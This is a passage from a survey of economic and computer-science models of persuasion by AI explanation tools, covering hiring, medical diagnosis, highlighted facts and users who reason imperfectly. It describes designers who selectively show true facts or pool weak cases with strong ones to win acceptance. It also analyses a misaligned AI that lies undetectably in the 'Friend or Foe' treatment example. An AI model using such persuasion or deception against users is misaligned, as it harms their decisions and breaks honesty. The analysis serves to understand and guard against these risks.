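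A user may also ask the system about many facts at once, as in the guessing game of Yachbes and Tardos, where the AI system wants as many guesses of "one" as possible. If the facts are independent, the system can persuade her about each one separately, and she guesses exactly as well as she would from the prior alone. If the facts are related, a message about one also carries information about others, and the system may be unable to keep her indifferent between guesses on all of them at once. In an example with six facts, she would get 3.1 right on average from the prior and 3.9 under the system's best policy. The system gets 5 guesses of "one" instead of the 5.8 it would get if the facts were independent, so its loss of 0.8 equals her gain in correct guesses.

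The paper also proves that under any policy that is best for the system, she can close at most half the gap between her accuracy from the prior and perfect accuracy. The proof uses a policy that is always available to the system. The system draws a second case at random from the prior and tells her that the truth is one of the two, without saying which. Each is equally likely, so she is willing to guess "one" wherever either case has a one. This gets the system enough "one" guesses to limit how much she can gain under any policy that is better for the system. The paper presents these results as alignment guarantees, but they are upper limits on her gain. She is guaranteed only to do no worse than with the prior.

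Competition between designers can reduce the user's loss. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who talks to several imperfectly aligned AI models, whose providers fix the models' conversation rules in advance. If some weighted average of the models' objectives is close to her own, then in equilibrium she does about as well as she would with a single perfectly aligned model. In the hiring example, one adviser might earn a fee for every acceptance and another the same fee for every refusal, while both also put some weight on her payoff. Averaging their objectives cancels the fees and leaves only her payoff. A weight too small to help her with one adviser could be enough with two who have opposite biases. If neither adviser put any weight on her payoff, no average of their objectives would resemble hers, and the result would not apply.

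### Users who know something the designer does not

So far the firm has known everything about the user, so it could predict what she would do after a convincing explanation. Suppose now that the hiring manager briefly interviews each candidate and forms an impression that the firm cannot see. Her impression is right 60 percent of the time, for sound and unsound candidates alike. The impression alone is worthless to her, because even after a good one the chance that the candidate is sound is only 69 percent.

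The interview is worth something to her once she has the tool, because the firm must now persuade her even when the interview went badly. A bad impression reduces the odds that a candidate is sound by a third. Her threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the convincing explanation has to bring the odds to 6 to 1 before the interview is counted. The firm can therefore attach it to all 600 sound recommendations but only 100 unsound ones. She accepts all 700 and gains 600 − 4 × 100 = 200, or 0.2 per recommendation. The firm could aim only at managers with good impressions, but acceptance would then be 45 percent instead of 70.

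Better private information does not always help her further:

| Accuracy of her own impression | Payoff from the impression alone | Payoff with the tool as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uninformative) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At 85 percent accuracy, the firm needs such strong evidence to overcome a bad impression that it changes its approach. It uses one explanation just strong enough to persuade her after a bad impression and a weaker one that persuades her only after a good one. She now accepts every candidate she likes, as she would have without the tool, and breaks even on the others, so the tool does not improve her expected payoff. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach*, shows in a more general model that expected payoffs need not consistently rise or fall as the user's private information becomes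 more precise.

Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, find the designer's best policy when the user has private information and quality varies continuously. In their example, a shopping platform promotes products whose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a customer benefits from buying if quality is above 3/4. If she has no private information, the platform reveals only whether quality is above 1/2, and her expected gain is zero. If she has a private hint, which is more likely to be favourable for better products, the platform sends one message for products with quality around 3/4, and she buys whatever her hint was. It sends another message for products that are much better or much worse, and she buys only if her hint was favourable.

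The platform leaves its best products out of the first message because a customer with an unfavourable hint thinks such high quality unlikely, so leaving them out weakens that message very little for her. A vague explanation can therefore accompany the best recommendations as well as some of the worst. The average gain is positive for a customer with a favourable hint and zero for one with an unfavourable hint. Guo and Shmaya show that the platform uses two messages only if the customer's hints are accurate enough, and otherwise divides products at a single cutoff.

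Users may also have different acceptance thresholds that the firm cannot see. Upper censorship is then often the firm's best policy, and it mainly hurts users with high thresholds. Suppose a firm reveals scores below 0.6 and pools those above. A user with a threshold of 0.6 does as well as under full disclosure, because she would accept every score in the pool anyway. A user with a threshold of 0.9 rejects the pool, whose average is 0.8, and gets nothing, whereas full disclosure would have let her accept the top tenth. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues prove that, when the spread of users' thresholds makes upper censorship optimal, the firm reveals more if it puts more weight on the user's payoff or if all users become more reluctant to accept.

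The designer could ask each user for her threshold and tailor the explanation to her answer. This provably gains the designer nothing when the user has two options and payoffs are linear in the state, though it can when she has more than two. The result depends on the designer having to ask. If the designer could infer from her past behaviour that her threshold was 0.6, it would give her the same convincing explanation for every score above 0.2. Those scores average 0.6, which only just meets her threshold, so her payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero. Personalised explanations are therefore a greater risk to the user when the system infers information from her behaviour than when she chooses what to tell it.

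The option to check recommendations also gives the manager leverage, because the firm has to be more honest to keep her from checking. Suppose she can find out for certain whether a recommendation is sound, but checking lowers her payoff by 0.2. Without the tool, she would check every case and get 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With the tool, she will accept without checking only if her posterior is at least 0.95, so the firm attaches the convincing explanation to only about 32 of the 400 unsound recommendations. Her payoff with the tool rises to 0.47, even though she no longer checks any cases.

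### When the designer's alignment is unknown

In all these examples the user knows what the designer wants. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops this assumption and also lets the AI lie. In its example, someone must decide which patients to treat. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The paper calls her the designer, but she has the user's role because she acts on what the AI reports. She knows from past data what share of patients need treatment. She can also give the AI other patient attributes, such as the pattern of their irregular heartbeats, and ask how those attributes relate to the need for treatment.

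The AI knows the truth and is either fully aligned and reports it, or fully misaligned and tries to do as much harm as possible. Either way, its report must be consistent with what the user already knows. Suppose she knows that 40 percent of patients need treatment, and she gives the AI an attribute that 40 percent of patients have. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, the AI is aligned and tells her so, and she gets 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute picks out the same patients, but the AI is misaligned and reports that none of them needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This report fits the 40 percent average, so she cannot detect the lie. She treats the 60 percent of patients who don't need it and gets −0.6. An AI that only wanted as many treatments as possible would tell the same lie, so she can suffer this loss even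 if the AI does not intend harm.

Her only protection is to limit what the AI can influence. If 30 percent of patients need treatment and she will accept at most 10 percent being treated wrongly, she can give the AI an attribute that singles out 10 percent of patients. The AI cannot persuade her to treat the other 90 percent, because at least half of them, or 45 percent of all patients, would have to need treatment, and in her data only 30 percent do.

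Fudenberg and Liang prove that if fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients in every known subgroup need treatment, she should give the AI an attribute that could identify exactly the right patients when the probability of misalignment is below one half, and nothing when it is above. For subgroups in between, the AI has more ways to lie, and an intermediate choice can be best. In the 40 percent example, she should trust the AI fully if the probability of misalignment is below one third. If it is between one third and one half, she should give the AI an attribute that singles out just under 20 percent of patients, which limits both her gain and her loss to about 0.2.

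She can do better if she also knows how much an attribute could reveal. When at most a third of patients need treatment, the best attributes to give the AI at moderate levels of distrust are ones that could prove that a patient needs treatment but could never be strong evidence that a patient does not. For example, if a quarter of patients need treatment, she should give the AI some information as long as the probability of misalignment is below two thirds.

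These results cover only extreme cases, in which the AI is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile. In the main model, the true relationship between attributes and need is also as favourable or as unfavourable as it could be. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment, which probably describes most commercial designers, for future work. Their user also decides only once, so she cannot revise her opinion of the AI after seeing how the treated patients fared.

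## Choosing between selected facts, full reasoning and a bare recommendation

In the examples so far, the designer could attach any message to any case. A company building a real tool usually chooses among a few formats. It can show the user some of the facts about a case, show how the system reached its recommendation, or give the recommendation alone. Each format limits which beliefs the designer can produce in the user, so the best policy from the earlier sections may not be available.

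### Highlighting a few facts

In the highlighting model of Guo and Spiess, a case is a list of features, such as the entries in a job application. The algorithm has access to all of them but can show the user only a limited number, always with their true values. A highlighting policy specifies which features to show in each possible case. The user knows how common each combination of features is, estimates the features she cannot see, and then decides. In the main model, the designer and the user both want her decision to be as accurate as possible.

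A naive user and a sophisticated user see the same screen and calculate different probabilities:

naive: Pr(case | the values shown)

sophisticated: Pr(case | the values shown, and the policy chose these features)

Suppose a case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, all four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm may show only one feature. It shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even. A sophisticated user can always work out both features from this rule. For example, if she sees that the first is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second is 0. A naive user ignores the rule, so when he sees the first feature he guesses the average, 4.5, for the second and is always off by 4.5. His average squared error over all cases is 10.25, whereas it would be 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second feature. With larger odd numbers in place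 of 9, the gap grows without limit.

A policy built for naive users can fail sophisticated ones just as badly. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 9. If the algorithm shows the first feature when the two are equal and the second when they differ, a sophisticated user again learns both values. A naive user infers nothing from which feature is shown, so the best policy for her shows the same feature every time, which leaves both kinds of user with an average squared error of 20.25.

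Choosing what to show is also computationally harder for a sophisticated user than for a naive one. For a naive user, the algorithm can treat each case separately. It tries every set of features it is allowed to show, works out what she would conclude from each, and keeps the set that brings her closest to the truth. With 43 features and a limit of three, there are 13,288 sets to try. For a sophisticated user, the meaning of a highlight depends on which other cases receive the same highlight, so the designer has to choose highlights for all cases together. Guo and Spiess prove that this is NP-hard even if every feature is binary and the algorithm may show only one. Their proof constructs a problem in which only two highlights are free, and the designer must divide the remaining cases between them so that the cases in each group are as similar as possible. This kind of two-cluster problem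 is known to be NP-hard.

When features are independent, showing the ones with the most surprising values works well for both naive and sophisticated users. Suppose each of many features is present in 10 percent of cases, and the algorithm has room to show about 10 percent of them. If it shows the same features in every case, the average squared error is 0.081 per feature. If it shows the features that are present, a naive user's error falls to 0.009. Some error remains because she still gives each hidden feature a 10 percent chance of being present. A sophisticated user infers that the hidden features are absent, so she makes almost no error.

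When features are correlated, an extra true fact can make a naive user's estimate worse. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have no fault, a fault only in part A, or a fault only in part B. If the machine has no fault and the algorithm shows nothing, she puts the chance of a fault at one third for each part, and her total squared error is 0.22. If the algorithm shows that part A works, she raises her estimate for part B to one half, and her error rises to 0.25. So even a designer who shares her goals sometimes does best by withholding information.

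### Ten facts about a house

Guo and Spiess applied their algorithms to American Housing Survey data on 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Each home has 44 characteristics, including the owner's estimate of its market value. The algorithm could show any characteristic except the value, and a simulated naive user then estimated the value and the other characteristics she had not seen. She assumed that the characteristics followed a joint normal distribution, which the researchers fitted to the same data. They gave the value half of the total weight in her error, and scaled the error to equal 1 when she sees nothing.

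| Characteristics shown | Same ones for every home | Chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing ten characteristics chosen for each home produced a lower error than showing all 43. When the algorithm could show any number and stop once the next one would not help, it showed 25 for the median home, and the error fell to 0.13.

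Guo and Spiess attribute this to noise, since characteristics only weakly related to the value can push the user's estimate in the wrong direction. The way the algorithm chooses also matters, because it has access to each home's reported value and, at every step, adds the characteristic that brings the user's estimates closest to the truth. Its choices therefore carry information about the value that the 43 characteristics don't contain. An algorithm without access to the value could not choose this way, so the gains from highlighting in practice are probably smaller. A designer with other aims could use the same procedure to make a naive user overestimate the value while showing her only true facts.

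The researchers also simulated a sophisticated user, who considered why the algorithm had chosen each characteristic. On artificial homes drawn from the fitted distribution, she did better than the naive user, with an error of 0.23 against 0.27 when both saw three characteristics. On the real homes, her error was slightly higher than the naive user's, at 0.26 against 0.25. The researchers say this is because the fitted distribution doesn't quite match real homes. Interpreting the algorithm's choices helps a user only if she has an accurate picture of the cases it explains.

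### True facts from a designer who wants acceptance

Guo and Spiess suggest that highlighting could still work reasonably well when the designer's and the user's aims partly conflict, because the algorithm can leave facts out but cannot alter them. A small invented example shows how much a designer can influence the user by leaving facts out.

A product has two features, each independently good with probability one half. The user's payoff is the number of good features minus 1.5 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses, so she accepts when she expects at least 1.5 good features. The designer wants her to accept and may show her one feature. The designer shows a good feature if there is one, and picks at random if both are good.

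A naive user who sees a good feature counts it as 1 and gives the other an even chance of being good, so she expects 1.5 good features and accepts. The designer has a good feature to show in 75 percent of cases, so she accepts 75 percent of the time. A sophisticated user reasons that seeing a good feature rules out only the case where both are bad. Both features are good in just one of the three equally likely cases that remain, so she correctly expects 1.33 good features and refuses. The naive user loses 0.17 on average each time she accepts.

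The designer can win over sophisticated users as well by changing the order in which it picks:

| What the designer shows | Naive user accepts | Naive user's payoff | Sophisticated user accepts | Sophisticated user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 25% | 0.125 | 25% | 0.125 |
| Always the first feature, good or bad | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| A good feature, at random if both are good | 75% | −0.125 | 0% | 0 |
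| The first feature if it is good, otherwise the second if it is good | 75% | −0.125 | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, a sophisticated user who sees a good first feature learns nothing about the second, so she expects 1.5 good features and accepts. If she sees a good second feature, she infers that the first is bad and refuses. No policy could get her to accept more than 50 percent of the time, because each case she accepts with one good feature must be balanced by a case with two. The designer therefore loses nothing with her by showing only true facts, and still persuades the naive users, who ignore the order. The presence of sophisticated users could protect the naive ones in the hiring example, but it does not here.

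Selective highlighting becomes easier as the number of features grows. If a product has ten features, each good with probability one half, the designer can find three good ones to show in about 95 percent of cases. A naive user then expects 6.5 good features in total, but the true average in those cases is 5.2, compared with the 5 she would expect without any information.

### Evidence that the designer can withhold but not forge

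Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 papers on verifiable evidence that a seller ends up disclosing everything. In the two-feature example, if the designer could show both features, a sophisticated user would assume that any feature it left out was bad. A designer with two good features would therefore show both, and the user would accept only then. The argument fails when the designer may show only one feature, because a missing feature is then no sign of bad news. Milgrom also studied a seller who can reveal only a fixed number of data points, and found that the seller shows the most favourable ones.

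Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) study the general problem in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*. In their model, each state comes with a list of the messages that the designer may send in that state, such as a candidate's real grades or test scores. The designer wants the user to accept, while the user wants to accept in the right states and refuse in the others. The paper compares a version of the game in which the designer commits to a policy for presenting evidence, one in which the user commits in advance to which evidence she will accept, and one in which neither commits.

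The designer's gain from commitment can provably be arbitrarily large. In the hiring example, suppose the firm holds a damaging fact about every unsound candidate, such as a failed reference, and no fact that proves a candidate sound. With commitment, it can promise to disclose the damaging fact for 250 of the 400 unsound candidates in every 1,000 and to show nothing for everyone else. The user then knows that 80 percent of the candidates without a warning are sound, which is just enough for her to accept all 750 of them. That is 75 percent of all candidates, the same share the firm could get accepted with complete freedom to design explanations. Without commitment, the firm has no reason to disclose any damaging fact. The user knows this, so seeing no warning leaves her belief that a candidate is sound at 60 percent, and she refuses everyone.

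The user, by contrast, doesn't need the power to commit. Hoefer and colleagues build on a result by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, who proved that the best rule she could commit to is also an equilibrium of the game without commitment. In the two-feature example, she could accept only when shown that the first feature is good. The designer's best response is to show that feature whenever it is good, and she then has no reason to change her rule. If she needed only 1.4 good features instead of 1.5, this rule would earn her 0.05 per case. If she instead let the designer show either good feature, chosen at random when both were good, she would expect only 1.33, refuse everything and earn nothing. She therefore benefits from asking for a specific fact, as long as she knows which one to ask for.

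Finding the best rule can be hard for either party. For the user, the better of always accepting and always refusing gives at least half of the best possible accuracy, and Hoefer and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more in general unless P = NP. The designer's problem is much harder to approximate, and in general any efficient method may fall short by a factor that grows with the number of states. But the designer's problem becomes easy when some message is available in every state, as silence usually is, including in the example with the damaging facts.

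In *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), commitment also helps the user, who is the receiver in the model. A sender has many true but noisy observations of some quantity and passes on exactly one. Both parties want the receiver's action to follow the quantity, but the sender's ideal action differs from the receiver's by a fixed amount. Without commitment, the sender picks an observation that favors the action it prefers. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so her action does not shift on average. But when the sender has many observations, even a small difference in preferences leads it to choose an extreme one, and extreme observations give a less precise estimate of the true quantity. If extreme observations are common enough, the receiver can learn more from a poorly informed sender who shares her preferences than from an expert who does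 not. With commitment, the sender passes on the most representative observation, however much the preferences differ.

The two models reach different conclusions about how a designer uses commitment because they assume different payoffs. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, the sender's loss grows with the imprecision of the receiver's action. The sender cannot change the receiver's average belief, so it can gain only by making the action more precise. The hiring firm gains when a belief crosses a threshold, so it wants to make cases on either side of it hard to tell apart. A tool that helps someone set a price or a dose is closer to the first situation, while one that supports a yes-or-no decision is closer to the second.

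### Showing or hiding the reasons behind a recommendation

A designer may also choose whether to show the system's reasoning. Li and colleagues call an AI interpretable if it shows what it detected and what it relied on, and uninterpretable if it gives only its recommendation. Their main example is a doctor reading an image.

In the model, the image has two regions, and each may contain an abnormality. The patient has the disease exactly when there is an abnormality in the critical region, regardless of what is in the other region. Neither the doctor nor the AI knows for certain which region is critical. Each has an attention skill, which is the chance of noticing an abnormality that is there, and a comprehension skill, which is the chance of picking the right region as critical. In the main model, neither ever sees an abnormality that is not there. Under the paper's assumptions, each diagnoses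 the disease exactly when they see an abnormality in the region they believe is critical.

Suppose the doctor finds nothing and the AI recommends diagnosing the disease. In an *attention difference*, the AI has detected an abnormality that the doctor overlooked in the region she considers critical. In a *comprehension difference*, the AI has also found nothing in that region and bases its recommendation on an abnormality in the other one. Li and colleagues prove that if the doctor can see the AI's reasons, an attention difference always changes her mind. A comprehension difference changes her mind only if her comprehension skill is below some threshold, because she has to accept that the AI is better at judging which region is critical.

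If she sees only the recommendation, she cannot tell which kind of disagreement it is and has to average over both. In an invented example that satisfies the paper's assumptions, 30 percent of patients have the disease, and the irrelevant region contains an abnormality in 15 percent of patients. Doctors notice 75 percent of abnormalities and the AI notices 90 percent. The AI picks the right region 90 percent of the time.

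Suppose a doctor who always knows which region is critical sees an abnormality in the irrelevant region and nothing in the critical one, and the AI recommends diagnosing the disease. This happens with about 147 of every 10,000 patients, of whom 76 are ill and 71 are healthy. If she sees only the recommendation, she puts the chance of disease at 52 percent and diagnoses all 147. If she could also see the AI's reasons, she would learn in 75 cases that it had found an abnormality in the critical region, which proves the disease. In the other 72, she would put the chance of disease at 1 percent and keep to her own view.

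As in the courtroom example, pooling strong cases with weak ones can make a recommendation persuasive even in the weak cases, because the doctor judges it by the average strength of the pool. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. They also find that a bare recommendation has more influence on a less attentive doctor, who is more likely to suspect that she has missed something.

The advantage does not hold for every doctor. In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI picks the right region 78 percent of the time. By the paper's formulas, a bare recommendation in that case always persuades doctors who pick the right region less than about 85 percent of the time. It persuades doctors above about 94 percent less often than the full reasons would, since they can discount a recommendation but cannot ignore an abnormality the AI points to. When the disagreement is reversed, with the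 doctor diagnosing the disease and the AI advising against it, a bare recommendation reliably persuades a narrower range of doctors.

A doctor who wants only to be right does not benefit from more persuasion, because she can never gain on average from having less information. Hiding the reasons can hurt her even when she and the AI agree. For example, both may conclude that the patient is healthy, although the AI detected an abnormality in the region she considers critical and discounted it because the AI treats the other region as critical. If she is good enough at judging which region is critical, seeing the AI's reasons would lead her to correct the mistaken diagnosis that the bare recommendation only repeats.

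### When hiding the reasons makes decisions more accurate

Li and colleagues show that this changes when doctors also worry about how competent they look. In their model, some doctors always pick the right region and others sometimes don't. Each doctor knows her own type, and an evaluator tries to infer it from her actions. In the main version, doctors care only about the evaluator's opinion.

With the numbers above, suppose the weaker doctors pick the right region 80 percent of the time. When they can see that a disagreement is about comprehension, they put the chance of disease at 85 percent and should follow the AI. A perfect doctor in the same position puts it at 1 percent and refuses to follow it. If the evaluator also sees the reasons, following the AI reveals that a doctor is one of the weaker ones, so all the doctors refuse.

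If the AI gives only its recommendation, even the perfect doctors follow it, as in the example with the 147 patients. The weaker doctors can then follow it too without revealing that they are weaker. Their accuracy rises by 3.3 percentage points over all patients, which is nearly all of what they were losing to concern for appearances. The perfect doctors' accuracy falls by 1.5 points because they now follow the AI when it relies on the wrong region. Average accuracy therefore improves if fewer than about 69 percent of doctors are perfect. The paper's general result is that hiding the reasons raises accuracy whenever the share of strong doctors is low enough.

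The evaluator isn't fooled in either case. She learns nothing about any doctor's type, because both types always act alike. The only effect of hiding the reasons is that all the doctors follow the recommendation instead of refusing it.

Li and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for a finding by DeStefano and colleagues (2022), who compared two inventory algorithms of similar accuracy. People followed the uninterpretable algorithm more often and performed better with it. The result fits the theory, but people might have followed the simpler display for other reasons, such as having less to read and fewer details to disagree with.

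### The assumptions behind the case for opacity

The effect of hiding the reasons depends on what kind of mistakes people make when they look. The model assumes that they overlook things but never see things that are not there, so an abnormality that the AI points out is conclusive. If people instead sometimes saw false abnormalities but never missed real ones, hiding the reasons would make the AI less persuasive when it recommends diagnosing the disease. Li and colleagues extend their proof to cases with very rare false alarms. With the numbers above, their condition requires a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. The condition is sufficient and probably much stricter than necessary, but real image readers raise false alarms far more often than that, so the proof does not cover them.

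The career result also depends on a bare recommendation persuading the strongest doctors, because the weaker ones copy them. In the example, the AI must pick the right region at least 89 percent of the time to do this. If doctors overlooked only 5 percent of abnormalities instead of 25, it would have to be right about 98 percent of the time, because a careful expert has little reason to think she has missed something. The argument for hiding the reasons is therefore strongest where experts often overlook things and the AI is very reliable. In that setting, an AI that points out what the experts overlooked would also be useful, and would give them a good reason to follow it.

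The paper suggests that firms could have the AI flag overlooked evidence without giving a competing interpretation. This could undo the benefit of opacity if users are sophisticated. Suppose the AI shows a flag whenever it has found something the doctor missed, and otherwise gives only its recommendation. A doctor who sees no flag can then infer that the disagreement is about comprehension. The perfect doctor in the example puts the chance of disease at 1 percent and refuses the recommendation, and the weaker doctors are in the same position as before. To keep the benefit, the designer has to hide the reasons even when they would persuade, which takes the same kind of commitment as in the hiring example with the damaging facts.

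For hiding the AI's reasons to help, weaker doctors must also be able to copy stronger ones. Li and colleagues note that if someone audits decisions afterwards, or requires doctors to document them, strong doctors may be able to show their skill by refusing the AI for good reasons, and hiding the AI's reasons may then no longer help. They also find that telling the evaluator afterwards whether the decision was correct makes no difference to doctors who care only about their reputation. If doctors also care about being right, it can improve their use of an AI that shows its reasons, but when concern for reputation is strong enough, an AI that hides its reasons still leads to better decisions.

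The paper also argues that a bare recommendation can encourage users to investigate for themselves, because they cannot check the AI's evidence. The example offered for this is weak. It assumes an AI that never notices any abnormality, so its recommendation is always negative and gives the doctor no information, while its reasons include a useful opinion about which region is critical. The example therefore compares a doctor who gets some help from the AI with one who gets none, and it is not surprising that the doctor without help looks harder. The paper states that the same logic holds if the AI's attention skill is above zero but small.

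Private consultation can also address career concerns, without hiding the AI's reasons from the doctor. Li and colleagues show that, when the disease and the irrelevant abnormality are equally common, accuracy improves if the doctor can privately consult an AI that shows its reasons and the evaluator sees only her final decision. The doctor then keeps all the information she would lose if the reasons were hidden. Private consultation isn't available everywhere, since the law sometimes requires professionals to disclose their use of AI. The paper cites a Texas law that requires health care practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

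## Modelling users who do not reason as the theory assumes

The doctors in the career model worry about how they look, but they calculate probabilities perfectly. Real users may misjudge what an explanation implies, as naive users of highlighted facts do. They may also reach the right probability and still make the worse choice, or respond to wording that contains no information about the case. Economists and computer scientists have modelled each of these errors, and some of them help the designer while others hurt it. The results are theorems and calculations about model users, apart from one small survey of people.

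### Users who sometimes make the worse choice

The firm's best policy for the hiring tool needs the manager to accept every time her posterior is exactly at her threshold of 0.8. *Quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes instead that people choose better options more often, but not always. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, apply it to persuasion. With two actions, the formula is:

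Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × advantage))

The advantage is what the user expects to gain by accepting instead of refusing, which is 5p − 4 in the hiring example. Her precision is λ. When λ is zero she accepts half the time, whatever the advantage, and as λ grows her choices approach the rational user's. At λ = 4, she accepts 98 percent of the time when she knows a recommendation is sound, 50 percent of the time at a posterior of 0.8, and 2 percent of the time at the prior of 0.6.

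The policy that gets 75 percent acceptance from a rational user gets 37.5 percent from this user, who follows its convincing explanation only half the time. Full disclosure gets 58.9 percent, and the best pooled policy gets about 60 percent. In every 1,000 recommendations, the best pooled policy gives the convincing explanation to all 600 sound ones and to only 35 of the 400 unsound ones, which raises this user's posterior to 0.944. On the graph of acceptance against posterior, this user has an S-shaped curve instead of the rational user's step at 0.8, and a straight line from the origin is tangent to that curve at 0.944.

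The firm's best policy depends on her precision:

| User's precision | Unsound recommendations with a convincing explanation | Acceptance | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 400 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 35 of 400 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 86 of 400 | 67% | 0.25 |
| Perfectly rational | 150 of 400 | 75% | 0 |

In this case, the user's errors hurt the firm and help her. The firm can no longer rely on barely persuading her, so it has to give her better information, which benefits her more than her mistakes harm her. Below a precision of about 2.4, the firm does best with full disclosure.

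A user's errors can also help the designer. Suppose that accepting gains the user 1 in 1 percent of cases, loses her 0.1 in 50 percent (the near misses) and loses her 4 in 49 percent. The designer can get a rational user to accept at most 11 percent of cases, by pooling the good ones with a fifth of the near misses. A user with a precision of 4 accepts that pool half the time. If the designer identifies the other near misses as such, she also accepts 40 percent of those by mistake, because she loses so little on each. She then accepts 22 percent of all cases, twice the rational user's maximum.

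If the designer instead sends one message for the pool and another for everything else, the near misses share a message with the disasters. The user then refuses nearly all of them, and acceptance falls to 5.5 percent. With a rational user, this two-message policy does just as well as one that reveals the refused cases.

Feng and colleagues prove several general results for a designer who cares only about acceptance:

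- Some form of upper censorship, which pools the best cases and reveals the rest, is optimal at every level of precision. The less precise the user, the more the designer reveals.
- The upper-censorship policy that is best for a rational user gets at least half of the best possible acceptance from any user, even if the designer doesn't know her precision.
- Two-message policies can do far worse. Even the best one can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of states, and the one that is best for a rational user has no guarantee at all.

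The guarantee of one half holds because a noisy user accepts the pooled cases half the time, and no policy can do better than having all of them accepted. The hiring example comes close to this limit when the user is almost rational, since the best policy then gets nearly 75 percent and the policy that ignores noise gets 37.5 percent. A designer therefore loses the most by ignoring noise when the user is almost rational.

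These guarantees weaken when the designer's profit depends on the state. In one of the paper's examples, two states are equally likely and the user should refuse in both. She loses 1 if she accepts in the first state and 2 if she accepts in the second. The designer profits only when she accepts in the second state, so he can profit only from her mistakes. The best way to encourage them is to hide a few second-state cases among many first-state cases. Roughly one case in ten in the pool should come from the second state if the user's precision is 10, and one in a hundred if it is 100. A mix suited to one of these users is nearly worthless to the designer with the other. The paper proves that no policy comes within any fixed factor of the best for every precision. This result has limited practical importance, because a user with a precision of 10 accepts a loss of 1 only about once in 20,000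 cases.

### Users who ignore small differences

Quantal response requires the designer to know how the user's errors are distributed. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) assumes only that the user chooses an action whose expected payoff is within some tolerance of the best one. The designer plans for whichever of these actions is worst for the designer.

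In the hiring example, a small error in the firm's estimate can end acceptance when the user is exactly at her threshold. Yang and Zhang's apple-seller example shows two other causes of such a collapse. The seller loses every sale if a good apple is worth 2 percent less to the buyer than expected, or if the seller's randomizing device labels 50.1 percent of the bad apples "probably good" instead of 49.9 percent.

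If the hiring manager has a tolerance of 0.1, the firm needs the same safety margin as before, with a posterior just above 0.82. That margin is worth 0.07 to her per recommendation. If her tolerance is 1 or more, the firm cannot count on her accepting any recommendation, because she may refuse even one she knows is sound.

With tolerant users, a designer may need more messages than there are actions. Suppose accepting gains the user 1 in 20 percent of cases, loses her 1 in another 20 percent and makes no difference in the other 60 percent. Her tolerance is 0.5, and the designer earns 1 whenever she decides correctly in a case that matters. With three messages ("accept", "refuse" and "it makes no difference"), she decides correctly in all 40 percent. With only two, the cases that make no difference must share a message with the others. Following at least one of the messages then gains her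 0.4 or less on average, which is within her tolerance, so she may ignore it. The designer can count on correct decisions in only 20 percent of cases, even though neither wants to mislead the other. Yang and Zhang prove that this factor-of-two gap can arise with just two actions and three states.

They also show that a fast exact method exists when there are few states or few actions, but not in general unless P = NP.

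### Users who misjudge the evidence

A user can also choose perfectly but get the probability wrong. Economists often describe this with a formula that David Grether proposed in 1980:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the explanation appears with sound recommendations than with unsound ones. Bayes' rule is the case where the exponents α and β both equal 1. If β is below 1, the user under-reacts to the explanation, and if it is above 1, she over-reacts. If α is below 1, she neglects the base rate, the share of recommendations that are sound.

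In the hiring example, the prior odds are 1.5 and the convincing explanation must raise them to 4. If the firm knows how she updates, its best policies are:

| How the user updates | Unsound recommendations with a convincing explanation | Acceptance | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 150 of 400 | 75% | 0 |
| Under-reacts (β = 0.5) | 56 of 400 | 66% | 0.38 |
| Over-reacts (β = 2) | 245 of 400 | 84% | −0.38 |
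| Neglects the base rate (α = 0.5) | 122 of 400 | 72% | 0.11 |

Under-reaction protects her because the firm has to offer stronger evidence, while over-reaction leaves her worse off than if she had no tool.

Most recommendations are sound, so base-rate neglect hurts the firm here by making the user give too little weight to a base rate that favours it. The same error would help the prosecutor in the courtroom example, where most defendants are innocent. With α = 0.5, the judge would convict 76 percent of defendants instead of 60.

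A user can over-react even if she understands each piece of evidence correctly. If an explanation presents the same fact in three ways and she treats these as three independent reasons, she in effect uses β = 3. The firm could then get 89 percent acceptance, and she would lose 0.55 per recommendation. This seems a real risk with language models, which can easily produce several fluent reasons that all rest on one fact.

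*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows how to find the designer's best policy for many such errors. The method works when the user's posterior depends only on the prior and the posterior that Bayes' rule would give, not on which other explanations she might have seen. The designer can then redraw its payoff graph to allow for her error and use the concave envelope as before. De Clippel and Zhang's 2020 working paper shows that Grether's formula meets this condition, as do updating from a different prior and some forms of wishful thinking. Treating related evidence as independent generally does not meet it.

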